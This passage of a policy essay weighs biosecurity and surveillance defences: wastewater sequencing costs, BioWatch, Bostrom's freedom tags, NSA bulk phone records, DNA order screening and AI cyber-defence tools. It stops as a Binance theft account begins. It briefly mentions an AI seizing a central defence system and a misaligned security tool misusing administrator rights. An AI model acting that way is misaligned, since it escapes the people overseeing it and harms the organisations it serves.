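Untargeted sequencing, also called metagenomic sequencing, reads a large random selection of the genetic material in a sample. Software then sorts the results, so the laboratory can find a virus it wasn't looking for. SecureBio Detection (2026), a US research group formerly called the Nucleic Acid Observatory, describes finding mumps in sewage downstream from an international airport. The virus exactly matched a vaccine strain that American doctors don't use, so it probably came from a traveller who had been vaccinated shortly before flying.

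Most of the genetic material in sewage comes from bacteria and other harmless sources, which makes rare viruses expensive to find. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues combined sequencing data from earlier studies with estimates of how many people were infected. They calculated that if 1% of a population caught Covid in a week, a billion sequences from its sewage would include between zero and 240 from the virus, depending on the study.

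### From the sewer to a decision

A wastewater sample in the American network goes through five steps.

1. A machine at the treatment plant usually draws small amounts of incoming sewage over several hours or a day and mixes them into one sample. A typical site reports two samples a week.
2. A laboratory extracts the genetic material and tests it, usually within two or three days of collection.
3. The laboratory or health department uploads the result to the CDC, typically four days later. Most health departments still did this by hand in 2024.
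4. CDC staff check the data on Thursdays and then publish them.
5. Local health officials decide whether the signal is real and what to do. They might test another sample, ask doctors to look out for the disease, offer vaccines or wait.

The median time from collection to upload fell from 14 days in 2022 to seven in 2024. Untargeted sequencing can now match that at its fastest. SecureBio Detection's fastest result so far was finding measles in a sample collected on 9 March 2026, which a partner reported to local health officials seven days later, on 16 March. The group sees a way to reach five days, and three with much more investment. AI now does the first review of suspicious sequences, which has removed one bottleneck by cutting the work of human reviewers by about 80%.

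Some surveillance results never reach anyone who could use them. *U.S. Genomic Surveillance*, a study from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026), found that some programmes have no connection to the local officials who would have to contain an outbreak. Some airport programmes don't routinely send their results to the nearest city.

### How much time sensitivity buys

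A more sensitive test gives its warning when fewer people are infected. The time gained is

doubling time × log₂(old threshold ÷ new threshold).

If infections double every week, detecting a virus when 1 person in 10,000 has caught it, rather than 1 in 1,000, gives about 23 more days of warning (7 × log₂(10)). If infections double every three days, the same improvement gives only about ten more days, although each day matters more.

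The table shows how many people in a city of a million would have caught the virus by the time officials act, if infections double weekly until then.

| Officials act | Detected at 1 in 10,000 | Detected at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days after detection | 400 | 4,000 |
| 37 days after detection | 3,900 | 39,000 |

If a city takes 23 extra days to respond, it loses the benefit of detecting the virus earlier with the more sensitive test. If officials never act, the choice of test doesn't affect how far the virus spreads.

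The value of the better test is therefore

chance that officials act × harm they avoid by acting sooner.

In this illustrative example, each avoided infection saves $1,000, so acting on the earlier warning after 14 days saves $3.6 million. If there is only a 10% chance that officials will act, the expected saving is $360,000. A rehearsed plan that raises the chance to 50% would increase the expected saving to $1.8 million without any improvement in the laboratory.

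Officials are more likely to act on a warning when they have something to offer, such as a vaccine. In 2013, Israel found polio in sewage from the town of Rahat and vaccinated children before the virus had paralysed anyone. It already had a vaccine and knew what polio does. When an unknown virus is first detected, officials might not know whether it causes disease, and they would be reluctant to close schools because of a few fragments of genetic material. They could still look for the virus in hospital patients, develop a test for it and ask researchers to start on a vaccine. Little is lost by taking these steps if the alarm is false, so officials can justify them sooner than restrictions.

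### What sensitivity costs

Grimm and colleagues estimated the cost of weekly sequencing at one site for a year. They counted a virus as detected once the laboratory had read 100 of its sequences. The ranges show how much the estimate varies depending on which earlier study supplied the data.

| Virus and method | Detected when 1% have caught it | Detected when 0.01% have caught it |
|---|---|---|
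| Norovirus-like, untargeted | $52,200–$141,000 | $141,000–$5.9 million |
| Covid-like, untargeted | $144,000–$11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
| Covid-like, with a capture panel | $69,100–$101,000 | $69,100–$287,000 |

Norovirus is relatively cheap to detect because it infects the gut and people shed a lot of it. A capture panel is a set of molecular probes that pull out the genetic material of viruses on a chosen list. It makes those viruses much cheaper to detect but may make an unexpected virus harder to find, so it can't fully replace untargeted sequencing.

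Detecting a Covid-like virus at 0.01% rather than 1% gains about 46 days of warning if infections double weekly. In the cheapest untargeted case, earlier detection adds $1.8 million to a site's yearly cost, or roughly $40,000 for each day gained. This cost recurs every year, though most years will bring no new pandemic.

Adalja and colleagues give a much lower price for sequencing, citing a programme in Houston that can run untargeted tests for as little as $500 a sample. At that price, testing two samples a week would cost $52,000 a year per site, or $52 million a year for 1,000 sites. Grimm and colleagues expected a site to pay about $52,000 to detect norovirus once 1% of people had caught it, so the same spending may buy too little sequencing to give early warning of a respiratory virus.

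However, the sewage samples behind those estimates date from 2022 or earlier, and methods have improved. SecureBio Detection belongs to CASPER, a network of laboratories that sequence wastewater. The network once found measles in sewage from more than a million people when only one of them was known to have it, and it has now detected measles 21 times. SecureBio Detection cautions that nobody has counted the measles cases the network missed, so we can't infer from these detections how sensitive the method usually is.

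*Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from regular use. It presents CASPER's data from 1,206 samples, taken at 27 sites serving 13 million people. The laboratories read about a billion pairs of sequences from each sample, and the results tracked trends in PCR tests and clinical cases for Covid, flu and RSV, a common respiratory virus. This shows that untargeted sequencing can follow familiar viruses, which is easier than recognising a new one while it is still rare.

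A country may not need this kind of sequencing everywhere, because a warning from one city is useful to the others. The National Academies' *Increasing the Utility of Wastewater-based Disease Surveillance for Public Health Action* (2024) recommends regular monitoring at places such as international airports, so that laboratories know what normal sewage looks like before an outbreak. SecureBio Detection's early results suggest that aircraft sewage is also easier to work with, because human viruses make up a much larger share of it.

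As another illustration, suppose 20 such sites cost $2 million each per year, or $40 million in total. If a pandemic costing $1 trillion strikes once every 50 years, its average cost is $20 billion a year, so the network pays for itself if early warning reduces that cost by 0.2%. If officials act on only one warning in ten, the reduction has to be 2% when they do act. The calculation relies on a forecast of pandemics, and AI could make the forecast worse.

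### What it does for ordinary epidemics

Wastewater monitoring would be worth funding without such a forecast if it saved enough on diseases that are already common. According to Adalja and colleagues, the CDC spent about $360 million a year on genomic surveillance from 2020 to 2025, mostly on wastewater. That is about $2 per person covered. Seasonal flu alone costs the United States roughly $11 billion a year in medical bills and lost work, so the programme would pay for itself if it reduced that cost by about 3%.

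It is not clear how much early warning wastewater monitoring gives in practice. The review *Sequencing the wastewater virome* reports that in Belgium, Covid levels in sewage rose up to a week before case counts. But laboratories in the American network typically take a week to report, so most of such a lead would be gone by the time the national figures appear. Local officials who see their own results after two or three days benefit more. During the Covid pandemic, wastewater data also helped doctors choose antibody treatments that worked against the local variant, and remained useful when people stopped getting tested. Adalja and colleagues want the government to review the past five years of data to see which outbreaks each method detected. Such a review would show whether the saving is anywhere near 3%.

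The case is easier to make for measles, because each outbreak is expensive and a vaccine is available. An outbreak of 72 cases in Clark County, Washington, in 2019 cost about $3.4 million, or $47,000 a case. A site that spent $52,000 a year on sequencing would break even by preventing slightly more than one case a year. Lungfish (2025), another American sequencing project, found measles in the wastewater of two states before anyone had reported a case there. But most places go years without an outbreak, so many sites would not prevent even one case a year.

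Sequencing has a more immediate benefit in hospitals, where faster diagnosis is a reason to use it even if no new virus ever appears. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) progress report describes 18 National Health Service sites that use untargeted sequencing on patients with severe respiratory illness. They reach a diagnosis in seven hours on average, compared with two to three days for standard tests, so doctors can choose the right treatment sooner. Eight large hospitals also send their data to a national system that looks for unusual patterns. It received about 900 samples last winter and found microbes suspected of causing disease in more than 90% of them.

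The two countries' budgets are moving in different directions. American funding fell to about $155 million in the 2026 financial year, much of it left over from emergency funds, and the president's budget requested $70 million for 2027. If the number of sites fell in proportion, fewer than 300 of the 1,500 that the CDC once funded would remain. The programme was still running on 9 October, when the CDC added new figures to its *National Wastewater Data for Respiratory Viruses* (2026).

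The UK is expanding a much smaller programme. The UK Health Security Agency had £1.3 million to assess new ways of finding viruses in wastewater (UKHSA, 2025). By July 2026 it was testing sewage from 31 sites for 12 priority pathogens. The government plans to extend hospital sequencing to 30 sites and to try sampling the air in busy places.

### BioWatch

Since 2003, the United States' BioWatch programme has sampled air for germs that terrorists might release in major cities. Staff take filters from the samplers to laboratories for PCR tests. In a 2012 review of plans for a faster version, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that it could take 12 to 36 hours to confirm a germ (GAO).

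From 2003 to 2014, BioWatch produced 149 mistaken detections, about one a month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can't be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015). Harmless relatives of the bacterium that causes tularemia seem to have triggered some of them. Homeland Security officials objected to the term "false positives" because the system had detected something real. But cities need to know whether they are under attack, and these alarms wrongly indicated that they were. As of mid-2012, local officials had never ordered an evacuation or handed out emergency medicine in response to a BioWatch alarm, according to the online encyclopedia WordDisk.

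BioWatch cost $87 million in the year before the 2015 audit. That is more than the president requested for all of the CDC's genomic surveillance in 2027, even before adjusting for inflation. GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) found that Homeland Security had tested the equipment without first specifying how well it needed to perform. The department therefore couldn't tell whether BioWatch would detect an attack, or whether upgrades were worth the money.

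Attempts to improve BioWatch also ran into trouble. In 2007 an official told Congress that an automated version would probably be four times cheaper to operate, but the Los Angeles Times (2012) reported a later estimate that it would cost about four times more. GAO's *Biodefense* warned that pollen, soil and diesel exhaust could set off the sensors planned for a replacement. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found BioWatch equipment in only 22 of the 50 states (DHS OIG). Congress has since agreed to dismantle the office that ran BioWatch and move its work elsewhere in the department, according to the legislative site Legis1.

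BioWatch had a harder task than wastewater monitoring because attacks are rare. Wastewater laboratories can regularly check their tests against natural outbreaks, which also give officials practice in using the results. BioWatch staff had no real attacks to learn from, and on an ordinary day their results were of little use to a hospital. The case for BioWatch depended almost entirely on how well it would work in an attack, which the department couldn't demonstrate.

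### False alarms and other costs

A large wastewater network could produce many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 sites each test two samples a week for 31 targets, and one test in 1,000 gives a false positive. The network would raise about 3,200 false alarms a year. If each took two days of staff time to investigate, the investigations would occupy 29 people full-time. Testing a second sample before raising the alarm would remove most random errors but add several days. A second test would not help if a harmless relative of the germ was present, because it would probably give a false positive too.

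Monitoring also uses laboratories and specialists that could do other work. SecureBio Detection had promising early results from sequencing bacteria in nasal swabs, but had to set the project aside for lack of capacity. In a public laboratory, monitoring might delay tests for patients. A programme that keeps trained staff in routine work can redeploy them in an emergency, which partly makes up for the work that monitoring displaces.

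Untargeted sequencing also picks up human genetic material. Identifying one person in the sewage of a million people would be very difficult, but a sample from a single building or aircraft contains material from far fewer people. Programmes can reduce the privacy risk by deleting human sequences before they store or share the data. Testing pooled samples is still much less intrusive than monitoring identified individuals.

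Pooled data can also harm whole communities. Adalja and colleagues warn that wastewater data could reveal how common HIV, other sexually transmitted infections and drug use are in a neighbourhood, and so stigmatise its residents. Publishing results only for large areas would reduce this risk, but health officials need local detail to find an outbreak. They could receive the detailed results in confidence, under rules that forbid the police, insurers and employers from using them.

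### Cleaner indoor air

Ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light reduce the amount of virus in the air people breathe. They work against a new airborne virus before anyone has detected it, and don't depend on an official deciding to act. They also reduce exposure to colds, flu and smoke.

If a classroom air filter costs $300, lasts five years and needs $80 a year for electricity and replacement parts, it costs $140 a year. If a child's missed school day costs a family $200 in lost work, preventing one missed day a year in the whole class would cover the cost of the filter. (These figures are illustrative.) Few trials have measured how many infections filters prevent in real buildings, and teachers may switch off noisy ones. Filters do little against diseases that spread through food, water or touch, and they help less when a virus passes between people talking face to face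 than when it spreads across a room. They also don't identify what is spreading, so they complement monitoring rather than replace it.

### Which methods pass the test?

Case reporting is close to strictly no-regret, because health departments use it every day to trace food poisoning, measles and other ordinary diseases. Faster electronic reporting would improve it at modest cost. Hospital sequencing looks low-regret where doctors use the results to treat patients, as they do in the UK.

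Wastewater PCR testing is low-regret for large towns and cities if results reach a named local official within a few days and that official has a plan for using them. Additional sites in thinly populated areas are harder to justify because each covers fewer people for a similar price.

An untargeted wastewater sequencing network of perhaps 20 or 30 sites, about the size of CASPER, is a low-regret measure, with airports among the first sites to choose. Its ordinary benefits probably don't cover its cost yet, but the possible loss is small compared with what an early pandemic warning could save. Expanding the network to 1,000 sites should wait for a trial of how early $500 tests can detect a respiratory virus.

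Air sampling for a short list of bioterrorism agents, as BioWatch has done it, does not qualify as a low-regret measure. Air filters in crowded classrooms and waiting rooms are a better candidate, and a school can buy one and see whether absences fall.

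## Surveillance-heavy defences and what they cost

Testing pooled sewage can show that a virus is spreading without identifying anyone who carries it. Other proposed defences involve watching individuals so that police can stop an attacker before the attack. These defences could prevent enormous harm, but a government could also use them against its own people.

### The case for watching everyone

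In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, partly because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass.

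Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes that nearly everyone opposes, and countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together. People also have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

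Bostrom arrives at surveillance by ruling out the alternatives. Keeping a dangerous discovery secret fails because someone else will make the same discovery. Restricting the materials fails if they are already in every home, and punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. The remaining general solution is to watch everyone closely enough to catch people while they are preparing an attack.

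Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that constantly uploads what its wearer sees and hears. AI checks the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that if each tag cost $140 a year, tags for everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of global economic output. A country of 300 million people would pay $42 billion a year.

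The surveillance system would take many years to build, while warning of a black ball might come only hours or days ahead. Bostrom therefore argues that waiting for clear evidence of the danger could be fatal. He presents this as one reason for surveillance and says the paper does not weigh it against the dangers of surveillance.

### Armour and hunting

In *My response to AI 2027*, published in July 2025, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, called for more defences that protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") and fewer that pursue attackers ("hunt down all the wolves"). Air filters and secure software are examples of the first kind, since they work without anyone knowing who the attacker is.

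Buterin gives two reasons for doubting universal surveillance. It needs a dominant power that can watch everybody, and in a world of rival states, one country's attempt to gain that power would look like a threat to the others. A powerful AI could also take over a central defence system and use it to attack. (The second reason is part of a wider argument about AI takeover.)

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario that Buterin was answering, agreed that armour is better when there is a choice. But in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), he pointed out that societies deal with murder by hunting murderers, because giving everyone body armour would not be feasible. He thought people should decide case by case.

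The need to police murder doesn't show that police must watch everyone. Detectives usually start with a body and look for the killer, and the prospect of prison deters many people. This system is tolerable even though it fails to prevent thousands of murders. Bostrom's argument for mass surveillance applies only where a single failure would be intolerable, so its strength depends on how likely a technology is to make such a failure possible and how much protective measures could reduce the damage.

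### The base-rate problem

Suppose 300 people in a country of 300 million are plotting a catastrophe. That is one in a million, and Bostrom finds it plausible that the share of people whom nothing would deter is higher. Suppose also that a monitoring system flags 99% of plotters and only 0.1% of everyone else.

| | Plotters | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 300 | 299,999,700 |
| Share the system flags | 99% | 0.1% |
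| People flagged | 297 | about 300,000 |

About one in every 1,000 people flagged is a plotter. If an investigator needed two weeks to clear each innocent person, clearing them all would take about 13,000 investigators a full year. If the system flagged different innocent people each month, the total could reach 3.6 million a year. Some would lose jobs or miss flights, and a few might be hurt when armed police came to the door.

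Bostrom suggests that if several cities were destroyed, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. This system would flag about a thousand innocent people per plotter, so its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.1% to 0.01% to reach that ratio.

A second check would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. With the same accuracy, it would leave 294 plotters and about 300 innocent people still flagged. But two checks often make the same mistake. Both may flag a graduate student who buys laboratory equipment and reads about dangerous viruses.

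The example also assumes higher accuracy than a real system would likely achieve. Developers can train a card-fraud detector on millions of past frauds, but there have been very few plots to destroy a city. Plotters would also learn what triggers an alarm and avoid it.

The three plotters the system misses are a more serious problem for Bostrom's argument. If each could destroy a city, three cities would still be lost even if the system caught 99% of plotters. Universal surveillance would therefore have to be almost perfect in the world that would justify it, although catching most of the plotters would still save many lives.

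Monitoring works much better when investigators already have reasons to suspect someone. If they applied the same system to 1,000 suspects, of whom 100 were plotters, it would flag 99 plotters and about one innocent person.

### How the data can be misused

The US National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk in late 2001, after the September 11 attacks. It gathered nearly all the call records of certain phone companies and kept them for five years. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, published a review of the programme, which the board's chairman summarised for Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (2014).

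Medine warned of "mission creep", the gradual use of data for purposes beyond the original one. This is a particular problem for Bostrom's proposal because he argues that freedom tags could pay for themselves, even if no black ball existed, by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes and reducing spending on police, courts and prisons. Extra uses strengthen the case for backups, but with surveillance they mean that a system the public accepted to prevent mass murder would also catch people for shoplifting, and perhaps later for attending a banned protest.

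People who know they are being watched may avoid lawful activities. Medine expected the phone records to discourage whistleblowers from calling journalists and to make it harder for campaign groups to speak confidentially with members and donors. Bostrom worries that people who felt permanently on the record would become bland and conventional. Neither measured the effect, which is hard to do because there is no record of the stories that sources never offer.

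Surveillance also gives the government more power over citizens. A government with everyone's phone records could find out which officials talk to reporters, or which opposition politician is having an affair. The board saw no sign that the NSA was doing this. It found mistakes, which it attributed to the programme's size and complexity, but no significant intentional misuse. It was concerned about how a future government might use the records, given the abuses of personal information in the twentieth century.

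### Spies who watch the watchers

Monitoring systems also attract spies. American law requires phone companies to help police set up wiretaps when the police have a court order or other legal authority, as the privacy group EPIC (2025) explains. The companies therefore run special systems to handle these requests, and Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group, got into some of those systems.

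In November 2024 the FBI and CISA announced that Chinese hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information that police had requested under court orders. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that they breached at least nine major American providers. The hackers' targets included the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance, who were then running for office.

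An FBI official said in Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) that the wiretap systems were only one of several targets. The hackers would probably have attacked the phone companies even if those systems had not existed. But wiretap systems, unlike ordinary phone records, list the people the police are watching.

In February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual activity in a system holding records of whom its surveillance targets had contacted. This second breach probably exposed the targets' phone numbers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026). A foreign intelligence service could use such a list to learn which of its agents the FBI had noticed and bring them home. News reports linked the breach to China, although Nextgov/FCW had not confirmed the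 link. The attackers got in through a third party, so protecting the records also depended on that party's security.

Secrecy can leave such weaknesses in place. In June 2022, a report commissioned by CISA warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks. Gallagher found that CISA kept it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden believes that earlier publication would have given Congress time to require better security and prevent the Salt Typhoon attacks. Former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used one of the reported weaknesses for early reconnaissance but not to break in, so it is uncertain whether earlier publication would have prevented the attacks.

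### Did the phone records prevent attacks?

The oversight board had access to classified briefings and documents. Medine reported that the board could not find a single threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

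The records gave investigators extra leads on known suspects, although the FBI had usually found the same information itself. They also helped to show that some foreign plots had no American connection, so agents could concentrate on other cases. The board judged that these benefits did not outweigh the harm to privacy and free speech, and that the programme lacked an adequate legal basis. It recommended ending the programme and deleting the records. Two of the five members disagreed with two of the board's twelve recommendations and with parts of its analysis.

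The board was more favourable about the Section 702 programme, named after a section of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Under it, the NSA collects the communications of targeted foreigners outside the United States with the help of American companies. In July 2014 the board concluded that the programme was valuable and had helped the government discover and disrupt particular terrorist plots. The board still raised privacy concerns, because the NSA also collects messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners.

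The base-rate calculation predicts this contrast, since the Section 702 programme started with people the government already had a reason to watch. But the programme also collected what people said, so its narrower targeting may not explain all of its success.

Narrowing a programme does not guarantee that it will be useful. In 2015 Congress replaced bulk collection with a system in which the NSA asked phone companies for the records of particular suspects and their contacts. The New York Times reported in 2020 that the replacement had cost $100 million over four years and led to only one significant investigation.

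### Adding an abusive government to the test

Elected governments have turned into dictatorships often enough that planners should consider the possibility of an abusive government when they assess a surveillance system that might operate for decades.

Suppose, for illustration, that universal monitoring would prevent $5 trillion of harm if a black ball appeared, but would let an abusive government do $5 trillion of harm it could not otherwise do. Leaving out running costs, the system is worth having on average only if the black ball is more likely than the abusive government. Reasonable people disagree widely about both probabilities.

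Whatever the probabilities, the system is not low-regret, because its possible loss is as large as its possible gain. It might still be the right choice for someone confident that a black ball is coming, but that person would be making a bet and should not present it as a no-regret precaution.

The harm could also be permanent. A dictator who relies on surveillance to find opponents has more reason to keep it than a company has to keep a disappointing security product. Bostrom acknowledges that better social control could protect despotic regimes from rebellion.

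Bostrom considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. This would reduce its effect on speech while it was off, but a future dictator could switch it on, a danger he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests a well-designed system could require permission from several independent parties and show officials only the information they legitimately need. These safeguards are useful against a dishonest officer, but a government that controls the courts and the police may be able to replace or threaten the independent parties.

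The oversight board's history shows how fragile outside scrutiny can be. Congress established the board in its present form in 2007, but it did not have all its members until May 2013, days before newspapers revealed the phone records programme. In January 2025 President Trump removed three members, which left the board without a quorum.

Bostrom's best reply is that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. The phone records programme supports this concern. The president started it on his own authority within months of the September 11 attacks, and the special court for intelligence surveillance did not approve it until 2006. But a country can prepare for a panic without building a surveillance system, by passing a law in advance specifying which emergency powers the government may use, who must approve them and when they expire.

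### Comparing designs

Surveillance systems differ so much that planners should judge each design separately. Four features matter most for how much harm a system could do.

| Design | What it collects | On whom | Time limit | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's freedom tag | Continuous video and sound | Everyone | None while the system runs | Human and AI overseers |
| NSA phone records, as of early 2014 | Numbers, times and lengths of calls | Nearly all customers of certain companies | Kept for five years | A secret court and the oversight board |
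| US police wiretap | A suspect's conversations | The suspect and people in contact with the suspect | Up to 30 days per order, renewable | A judge |
| US DNA order screening | Customers' details and orders | Buyers of synthetic DNA | Kept for at least eight years | A federal standards agency |

A wiretap intrudes more on its target than the bulk collection of phone records does, but it affects far fewer people. A judge must also approve it first. The NSA's own officials decided which phone numbers were suspicious enough to search for in the agency's database of phone records.

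Small changes in the rules can greatly limit surveillance. When NSA analysts searched for a suspicious number, they could see the numbers it had contacted, those numbers' contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number had 100 contacts, a search could reach a million numbers (100 × 100 × 100). As a temporary safeguard, the board recommended stopping at the second step, which would cut the total to about 10,000. It also wanted the NSA to delete records after three years and submit its reasons for each search to the court.

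### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can check their customers without watching anyone else. Researchers buy synthetic DNA for work on things such as vaccines and crops, but someone could also try to buy part of a dangerous virus. AI makes this check more important because someone can learn a procedure from a model but still has to obtain the physical materials.

In general terms, screening has three steps.

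1. The company confirms that the customer is a real person or organisation with a legitimate use for the DNA.
2. Software compares the order with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins.
3. If the software finds a match, a specialist reviews the order, asks the customer about it if necessary, and reports any concern that remains.

American suppliers of synthetic DNA began screening orders voluntarily in the 2000s. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, describes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life science research will have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen every order above a minimum length. Under the policy, machines that print DNA in the customer's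 own laboratory will have to refuse jobs that an approved screening program has not authorised. NIST, the US standards agency, will test whether the screening works. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Privately funded laboratories are exempt, and suppliers that serve only them have little reason to pay for screening. An attacker could look for such a supplier. NTI wants Congress to extend the rule to every supplier. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for a legal requirement, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Manufacturers that already screen would benefit commercially if cheaper rivals had to do the same. Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) lists regulatory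 capture, in which an industry gains control of its own rules, among the policy's challenges.

The base-rate problem applies here too, but false alarms do much less harm. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders a year, one of which is malicious, and the software flags 1% of the harmless ones. Specialists would review 10,000 harmless orders. If each review took an hour and cost $100, the total would be $1 million, or $1 per order received. A wrongly flagged customer might have to answer questions and wait a few days for a parcel. Delays still matter to scientists. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) include low cost and little inconvenience for legitimate customers among their goals for 2030. Their funding organisation, Sentinel Bio, also wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers.

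Screening synthetic DNA orders has no benefit if nobody tries to misuse synthetic DNA, so it isn't a no-regret measure. But a system that cost $20 million a year would pay for itself if it prevented one $1 trillion pandemic every 50,000 years. An abusive government could use the screening records to find out who buys DNA and what they are working on. This could harm some scientists and companies, but it would not help the government find its political opponents.

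The records are the weakest part of the design. Suppliers must keep them for at least eight years, longer than the NSA kept phone records. A database of companies' orders would reveal valuable research to a spy. Investigators may need old orders to trace an attack, but suppliers could reduce the risk by encrypting the records, storing them offline and deleting them when the legal period ends.

### When monitoring is low-regret

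The 9/11 Commission, which Medine quoted, wanted the government to keep a power only if it could prove that the power "actually materially enhances security". A low-regret monitoring measure should meet that standard, among others.

- **It watches a step that attackers need and few other people take.** Buying synthetic DNA is such a step, while making a phone call is not.
- **A false alarm leads to a question.** Police should need other evidence before they search or arrest anyone.
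- **It collects little and deletes it on a fixed date.** Hackers and future governments cannot misuse records that no longer exist.
- **Outsiders can test it.** They need access to its results and the right to publish what they find, including how many real threats it caught and how many innocent people it flagged.
- **It ends unless legislators renew it.** The government should have to show results each time.
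- **Its worst misuse would do limited harm.** Planners should estimate the damage under an abusive government and after a complete theft of the data, and reject the measure if either exceeds a limit set beforehand.

DNA screening comes close to meeting these conditions, provided NIST gets the money to test it and suppliers protect their records. Wiretaps of named suspects can meet them where judges are independent. The NSA's bulk collection of phone records failed the first condition because it covered nearly everyone. Freedom tags would fail the last condition even if they worked perfectly.

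## Hidden dependencies created by AI defensive tools

Many organisations already do a narrower kind of monitoring, using AI to check their own networks and code for signs of attack. These tools can work very well, but an organisation that buys one may come to depend on the tool, its underlying model and its vendor without anyone deciding that it should. The purchase price doesn't reflect these dependencies, which can make an organisation regret a purchase that otherwise made sense.

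### What AI adds to a defence

*Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), written for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, argues that AI helps defenders mainly through speed and scale. Malicious software can spread through a network while a person is still reading the first alert, and a large network produces more data than any team can read. Defenders can also pool what they learn about attacks, which is harder for attackers who have to work in secret.

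AI can already find and fix flaws at this scale. In an August 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and fixed 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 searched nearly 6,000 files of the Firefox browser's code in two weeks and found 22 flaws. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity. The audits that exposed the PHP flaws later that year also relied on AI.

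AI can sort through suspicious messages on a similar scale. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance credits its AI systems with stopping 22.9 million scam and phishing attempts in the first quarter of 2026, or about 250,000 a day, according to The Block's *Binance says AI security systems prevented $10.5 billion in user losses* (2026). If a person needed one minute to check each attempt, Binance would need more than 500 people to check them all. The company's claim to have prevented $10.5 billion in losses is less certain, because nobody knows how many customers would have fallen for the scams.

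AI could also reduce technical debt, the old code and postponed repairs that make a system harder to change. A bank may run a program whose developers retired years ago, and its staff may be afraid to change it. A model can explain the code, write tests for it and translate it into a safer language. The translation would permanently remove whole groups of flaws, even if the bank later stopped using AI.

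### Who can afford to search more code?

Withers' main worry about costs is that the best AI is expensive to run. A traditional security program costs almost nothing to run on one more computer, but a model that reasons for hours about each piece of code costs more with every piece it examines. This expense falls more heavily on defenders, because they have to search everything while attackers can choose where to look.

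Suppose a thorough search costs $50 per thousand lines of code. (The prices, companies and hospitals in this section's examples are illustrative.) A company with 20 million lines would pay $1 million, and would have to pay again as its code changed. An attacker could search the 100,000 most promising lines for $5,000. Withers notes that the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen at least tenfold a year. At that rate, the company's bill would soon fall to $100,000. But by then a newer, more expensive model might find flaws that the cheaper one misses.

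The argument about cost is strongest for code that only one company uses. If 1,000 companies use the same 20 million lines, they can share one search for $1,000 each. A company can also limit its initial cost by starting with the parts of its system that face the internet. For widely used software, DARPA's cost of $152 per task suggests that money is not yet the main obstacle. Developers have more trouble finding people to check and install the fixes.

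Attackers may have the advantage for now. Binance's research arm has estimated that AI is twice as good at exploiting flaws as at detecting them. Rescorla (2026) also judges that the situation favours attackers, in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*. This is no reason for defenders to go without AI, since attackers would keep using it anyway.

### Access rights and the Binance theft

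An AI tool that isolates computers, resets passwords or installs fixes needs administrator rights over much of the network, while one that only writes reports needs little access. Anyone who takes control of the tool gets those rights too, and a misaligned tool could misuse them without an attacker. Withers compares the danger to an autoimmune disease, because an attacker could trick a tool that quarantines suspicious users into locking out the defenders.

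The theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026 shows how attackers can use a company's own AI. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's account.

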